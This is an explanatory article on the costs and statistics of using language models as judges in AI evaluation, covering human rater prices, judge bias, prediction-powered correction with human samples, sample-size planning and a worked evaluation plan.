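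OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts took thousands of hours of raters' time for its training comparisons alone. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour, and evaluating one model on 805 prompts cost $242, or 30 cents per comparison. At that wage, 30 cents pays for about 52 seconds of work. A crowdworker can choose between two short lists of toys in that time, but can't check an explanation of the Great Depression.

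Professionals cost far more, mostly because their comparisons take longer. Mercor, a company that hires experts to train and evaluate AI models, reported an average rate of $90 an hour in November 2026, up from the $86 that Fortune (2026) reported in January. Mercor's August 2026 advertisement *Business Domain Expert* offers accountants, marketers and other specialists $60 to $80 an hour. They first solve a task themselves, which takes 3 to 10 hours, and then spend about two hours ranking and scoring five models' attempts at it.

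Two hours for five attempts is 24 minutes each, so comparing two would take about 48 minutes and cost $48 to $64. At Mercor's average rate, the 2,000 hours of expert time OpenAI's GDPval test needed for each model would cost $180,000. These figures cover the experts' pay but not any markup Mercor charges its customers.

A human panel is also hard to keep together. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes less feasible as the organisers lose access to the original experts. A new group would give somewhat different scores, so a fair comparison could require repeating the whole study.

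### The price of a judge

The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues compared had list prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. Suppose a judge reads 805 pairs in both orders, and each prompt with its two answers and the instructions takes about 1,500 tokens. The total is

$$805\times2\times1{,}500\approx2.4\text{ million tokens},$$

which costs between $0.36 and $12.

| Evaluator | Cost per comparison | Cost of 805 comparisons |
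|---|---|---|
| Model judge, April 2026 (input only) | $0.0005–0.015 | $0.36–12 |
| AlpacaFarm's simulated raters, 2023 | $0.012 | $10 |
| AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, 2023 | $0.30 | $242 |
| Professionals at Mercor's advertised rates | $48–64 | $39,000–52,000 |

The professionals compared long pieces of work, so the cost in the last row reflects both a harder job and more expensive raters.

Norman and colleagues left out the cost of output because their judges wrote short verdicts. For a judge that reasons at length, output can cost more than input. If the most expensive judge wrote 1,000 tokens before each verdict, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the total would rise from $12 to about $52. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) also lists hidden reasoning tokens and price changes among the reasons its cost comparison is only a snapshot.

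The larger omitted cost is the human work needed to check the judge. Having three crowdworkers rate each of 100 pairs costs $90 at AlpacaFarm's prices, several times the cost of the judge's input. With professionals, the same check would cost at least $14,000.

Evaluators have to repeat this check when they change the judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that judges were right 96.5% of the time on average when they classified answers as accurate or not. But switching models moved the judges' leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9 points. If a developer switches judges between two versions of a product, a rise in the score may come from the new judge.

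A judge can go out of date even if it doesn't change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for models trained specifically to judge. These can be small and accurate, but they learn from the answers of existing models and may later have to judge answers from better ones.

### Why more judge verdicts do not remove bias

Judge verdicts are cheap, but buying more of them doesn't correct a judge's bias. In the earlier example, a judge gives a model a 60% win rate when people give it 45%. Going from 805 prompts to 80,500 would cut the margin of error from 3.4 percentage points to 0.34, but the result would still be 15 points too high.

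Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write a judge's bias as

$$\text{bias}=(1-q)(1-b)-(1-p)\,b.$$

Here *b* is the model's true win rate, *p* is the share of its wins that the judge labels correctly, and *q* is the share of its losses that the judge labels correctly. The first term counts losses that the judge marks as wins, and the second counts wins that it marks as losses. Neither term depends on the number of prompts.

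At 85% agreement, the bias can be up to 15 points in either direction. In the worst case, the judge might rank two models in the wrong order even if their true win rates were almost 30 points apart.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 true-or-false questions, gets 80 right, and its answers are used as the answer key. Model X gets the same 80 right and 5 more. Model Y gets those 80 right and 15 more. A model loses a point for each question it gets right and the judge got wrong, so X scores 95 and Y, the better model, scores 85.

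By contrast, Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random, and it ranked models almost perfectly.

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluators either treat the judge's verdicts as true or use rules of thumb, such as combining the results of several prompts. It proposes building the judge's error rates into the calculation. In a simple version, if the judge gives a model a win rate of *w′* and wrongly awards it a share *f* of its losses, the corrected win rate is

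$$w=\frac{w'-f}{p-f}.$$

In the example above, suppose the judge correctly identifies all of the model's wins (*p* = 1) but counts 27% of the model's losses as wins. The formula gives (0.60 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or 45%, which is the true win rate. But estimating those error rates requires human verdicts, and the rates may differ for the next model.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

A more direct method is to have people rate a random sample of the items and measure the judge's bias there. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to work by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, who later added a way to tune how much the judge counts. The tuned estimate is

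$$\hat\theta=\bar h_n+\lambda\,(\bar j_N-\bar j_n).$$

Here *h̄ₙ* is the win rate from human raters on *n* sampled items, *j̄ₙ* is the win rate from the model judge on the same items, and *j̄_N* is the win rate from the judge on a much larger set of *N* items. The weight λ is 1 in the original method and usually lower in the tuned version.

Suppose people rate 300 pairs and prefer the new model in 47% of them. The judge prefers it in 61% of the same pairs and in 60% of a larger set of 10,000 pairs. With λ = 1, the estimate is 47 + (60 − 61), or 46%. The judge's bias of about 14 points appears in both of its win rates and cancels out. The remaining one-point difference is evidence that the 300 pairs happened to favour the new model slightly.

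The correction also adds noise, because the judge disagrees with people on some of the 300 pairs. With λ = 1, this noise can outweigh the benefit. The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. With the best weight and an unlimited number of judge verdicts, *n* human ratings are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

ratings used alone. If each answer wins half the time according to both people and the judge, an agreement rate of *a* gives ρ = 2*a* − 1, and the best weight is also ρ. The table shows what 300 human ratings are then worth.

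| Agreement with people | Correlation ρ | Worth with λ = 1 | Worth with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 214 | 330 |
| 68.3% | 0.37 | 237 | 347 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 500 | 588 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 1,500 | 1,579 |

A judge with 65% agreement, about as good as AlpacaFarm's, adds the equivalent of only 30 ratings, and with λ = 1 it makes the estimate worse than using the human sample alone. With 85% agreement, the margin of error falls from 5.7 points to 4.0. The second row comes from *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), in which GPT-5.2 matched human preferences from LMArena 68.34% of the time. So even with a recent model, the gain on ordinary chat votes can be small.

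Whether the correction saves money depends on who the raters are. At 85% agreement, the judge replaces 288 ratings, which would cost about $86 from crowdworkers or $14,000 to $18,000 from professionals. Judging 10,000 pairs in both orders costs $4.50 to $150 for input, so an expensive judge can cost more than the crowdworker ratings it replaces.

The method needs a random sample, or at least one where each item's chance of selection is known. Arena meets neither condition in its simplest form, because it uses earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends the method to rankings built this way.

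### The limit on savings

The formula above implies that no number of judge verdicts can replace the human sample unless the verdicts correlate perfectly with the human ratings. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for scores of 0 or 1 and random samples, no other unbiased method can do better without modelling how the verdicts depend on the prompt. They also prove that if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true score, ρ² is at most one half. In that case, adding the judge's verdicts helps at most as much as doubling the number of human ratings.

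An example shows why. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. Even if the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, it must also reject 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. In this case, where the judge catches every failure and its accuracy equals the model's score *x*, the gain is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}=2x,$$

or 1.8 when *x* is 0.9. It approaches 2 as both become perfect.

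Most judges do worse than this. A judge that accepted 90% of this model's answers at random would be right 82% of the time and have no bias on average. But its verdicts would contain no information about which answers were correct, so it would save no ratings.

The limit applies when the model is at least as good at its task as the judge is at judging, which is common for new models. It does not apply to a typical comparison between two similar models, because the win rate is about 50% and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The gain then depends only on the correlation, and with balanced verdicts the gain exceeds 2 only when agreement is above 85.4%. Few judges reach that on close comparisons of open-ended answers. The experts in MT-Bench agreed with each other only 81% of the time, even with ties excluded.

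Judges can also save more when an answer is much easier to check than to write, or when the evaluated model is weak. If a judge makes half as many errors as the model it evaluates, the maximum gain rises from 2 to 4.

In experiments with models from 2024, however, Dorner and colleagues rarely found gains above 2, the equivalent of doubling the human data. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the gain came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gain from yes/no verdicts passed 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final choices helped somewhat. Analysing MMLU's 57 subjects separately helped little. When Claude judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded 2 in only six subjects.

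The same mathematics applies when cheap crowdworkers replace the model judge and experts provide the trusted sample. If the crowdworkers are right less often than the model they are rating, adding their verdicts helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert ratings.

### How many human ratings to buy

Evaluators often collect some human ratings to validate a judge, then report only the judge's scores. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, instead treats the human rating as the quantity to estimate. The judge first rates every item, then people rate a sample chosen with known probabilities. Because the evaluator controls those probabilities, the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly.

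Let *n\** be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge. Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number needed with one:

$$n=\frac{1-\rho^2}{1/n^*-\rho^2/N}.$$

If *n\** is 200, ρ² is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 items, people need to rate 65. If the judge rates only 400, people need to rate 93. However many items the judge rates, people need to rate at least *n\**(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

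The value of ρ² has to come from a pilot study, and a small pilot can easily overestimate it. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. The method also assumes human ratings are correct, so it cannot fix unclear instructions or errors the raters share.

#### Items on which the judge is weak

A judge may predict human verdicts well on some kinds of item and badly on others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86, depending on the quality being rated. The evaluator should then have people rate a larger share of the items on which the judge is weak. If human verdicts vary equally within every kind of item, the best share of each kind for people to rate is proportional to √(1 − ρ²).

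In the cases Kim studied, this saved at most 12.9% compared with sampling every group at the same rate. In one example, the judge rates two groups of 500 items, with ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best plan needs 94 human ratings, and sampling both groups at the same rate would need about 101. Kim compares the best plan with a badly chosen one that needs 195.

Evaluators can also go too far in the other direction. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends declaring a tie or sending the pair to people when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Suppose the verdict changes on 500 of 2,000 pairs, and the judge agrees with people on 80% of the other 1,500. The evaluator wants the precision that 600 human ratings would give without a judge. If human verdicts are evenly split in both groups, the options under Kim's formula are as follows.

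| Plan | Ratings of flipped pairs | Ratings of stable pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, at random | about 150 | about 450 | 600 |
| Every flipped pair, plus a sample of the rest | 500 | 256 | 756 |
| Same sampling rate for both | 119 | 358 | 477 |
| Best split | 139 | 333 | 472 |

Sending every flipped pair to people takes more ratings than having no judge. It makes sense if each pair needs the right verdict, for example as training data. For an overall win rate, it uses too many ratings on a quarter of the prompts. Under the best split, the evaluator must weight the results so that flipped pairs count for 25% of the total rather than 139 out of 472.

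### A test for replacing raters

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether using a model judge with no human sample is justified. The test itself needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, measure how closely the judge and the left-out rater each match the remaining raters.
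2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matches at least as well as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater matches at least as well as the judge. Both shares include ties.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance ε. If so, the judge beats that rater.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

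The allowance reflects the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose an expert matches the other raters at least as well as the judge does on 85% of items, and the judge matches them at least as well as the expert does on 75%. The judge can still win this comparison if there are enough items for a significant result. A judge that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but may still be worse than the people it replaces.

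Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed the test with some form of prompt. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench, where even GPT-4o failed to beat any of the three experts. This result is weak evidence against the judges because each item had only about two expert verdicts. Leaving one out usually left a single verdict as the standard, and a judge rarely passes the test when the standard is that noisy.

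On SummEval's machine-written summaries, GPT-4o-mini beat none of the raters with a plain prompt, but it beat 77% of them on average when the prompt included four worked examples.

The test does not check whether the judge favours one of the models it will compare. It pools all the items, so a judge could pass while overrating its own answers. The test also gives its highest score to a judge that always predicts the majority verdict, so it cannot reward a judge for being right when most raters are wrong. A judge that passes is a reasonable choice for quick checks during development, but a published comparison between similarly performing models still needs a sample of human ratings.

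### A plan for one evaluation

Suppose a company wants to know how often a new version of its assistant gives better answers than the current one, to within about 4 percentage points. Without a model judge, this would take about 600 human ratings. The company has 2,000 recent requests that neither version has trained on and that nobody used to choose between earlier versions. It also has 50 requests about medicine or law.

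1. **Programs check what they can.** They run any code in the answers and check word limits and formats. The company reports these results separately from the preferences.
2. **Experts judge all 50 medical and legal pairs.** At $48 to $64 each, this costs $2,400 to $3,200. The company reports these results separately too, because an average over everything could hide a dangerous decline.
3. **Three raters and the judge try out the guide on 100 other pairs.** If the raters often disagree, the company rewrites the guide before going further. In this example, the judge agrees with people on 80% of the pairs where its verdict does not flip.
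4. **The judge compares the answers to all 2,000 requests in both orders.** At $2 per million input tokens, this costs $12 before output. The verdict flips on 500 pairs, which count as ties.
5. **People judge a random sample from each group.** The best split at 80% agreement needs 472 ratings. But the pilot was small and the true agreement could be as low as 72%, so the company buys 535: 390 stable pairs and 145 flipped ones. The raters do not see the judge's verdicts or which version wrote which answer.

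The results might look like this, with each figure showing the new version's win rate.

| Pairs | Judge, all pairs | Judge, sampled pairs | People, sampled pairs | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable verdict (1,500) | 58% | 57% | 53% | 53.6% |
| Flipped verdict (500) | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| All 2,000 | 56% | – | – | 53% |

For the stable pairs, the best weight is about 0.6, so the corrected rate is 53 + 0.6 × (58 − 57) = 53.6%. The overall rate weights the two groups at 75% and 25%. If the company had used only the judge's verdicts, it would have reported 56%, with a margin of about 2 points, and declared the new version better. The corrected result is 53%, with a margin of about 4 points, so the two versions could be equally good.

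The pilot used 300 human ratings and the main sample 535, for a total of 835, while an evaluation without the judge would have needed only 600. The judge therefore saves ratings only if the company uses it again. Each evaluation saves 65 ratings, so the total saved exceeds the pilot's 300 in the fifth evaluation, if the judge and its prompt stay the same. For a single evaluation with inexpensive raters, the company would do better to skip the judge and buy 600 human ratings.

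The company's report should give the corrected win rate and its margin, with the judge's own figure beside it so that readers can see the size of the correction. It should also state:

- how the company chose the requests and the human sample, and how it weighted the two groups
- who the raters were, what their guide told them, how often they agreed and how the company counted ties
- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, how often its verdicts flipped, and whether it shares a developer with either assistant
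- how many versions of the assistant the company tried before this one

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) has a fuller checklist for designing and reviewing such studies. One of its first questions is whether the judge evaluated models' answers or labelled text from another source. Publishing the individual verdicts, where privacy allows, would also let others repeat the correction with a different judge.
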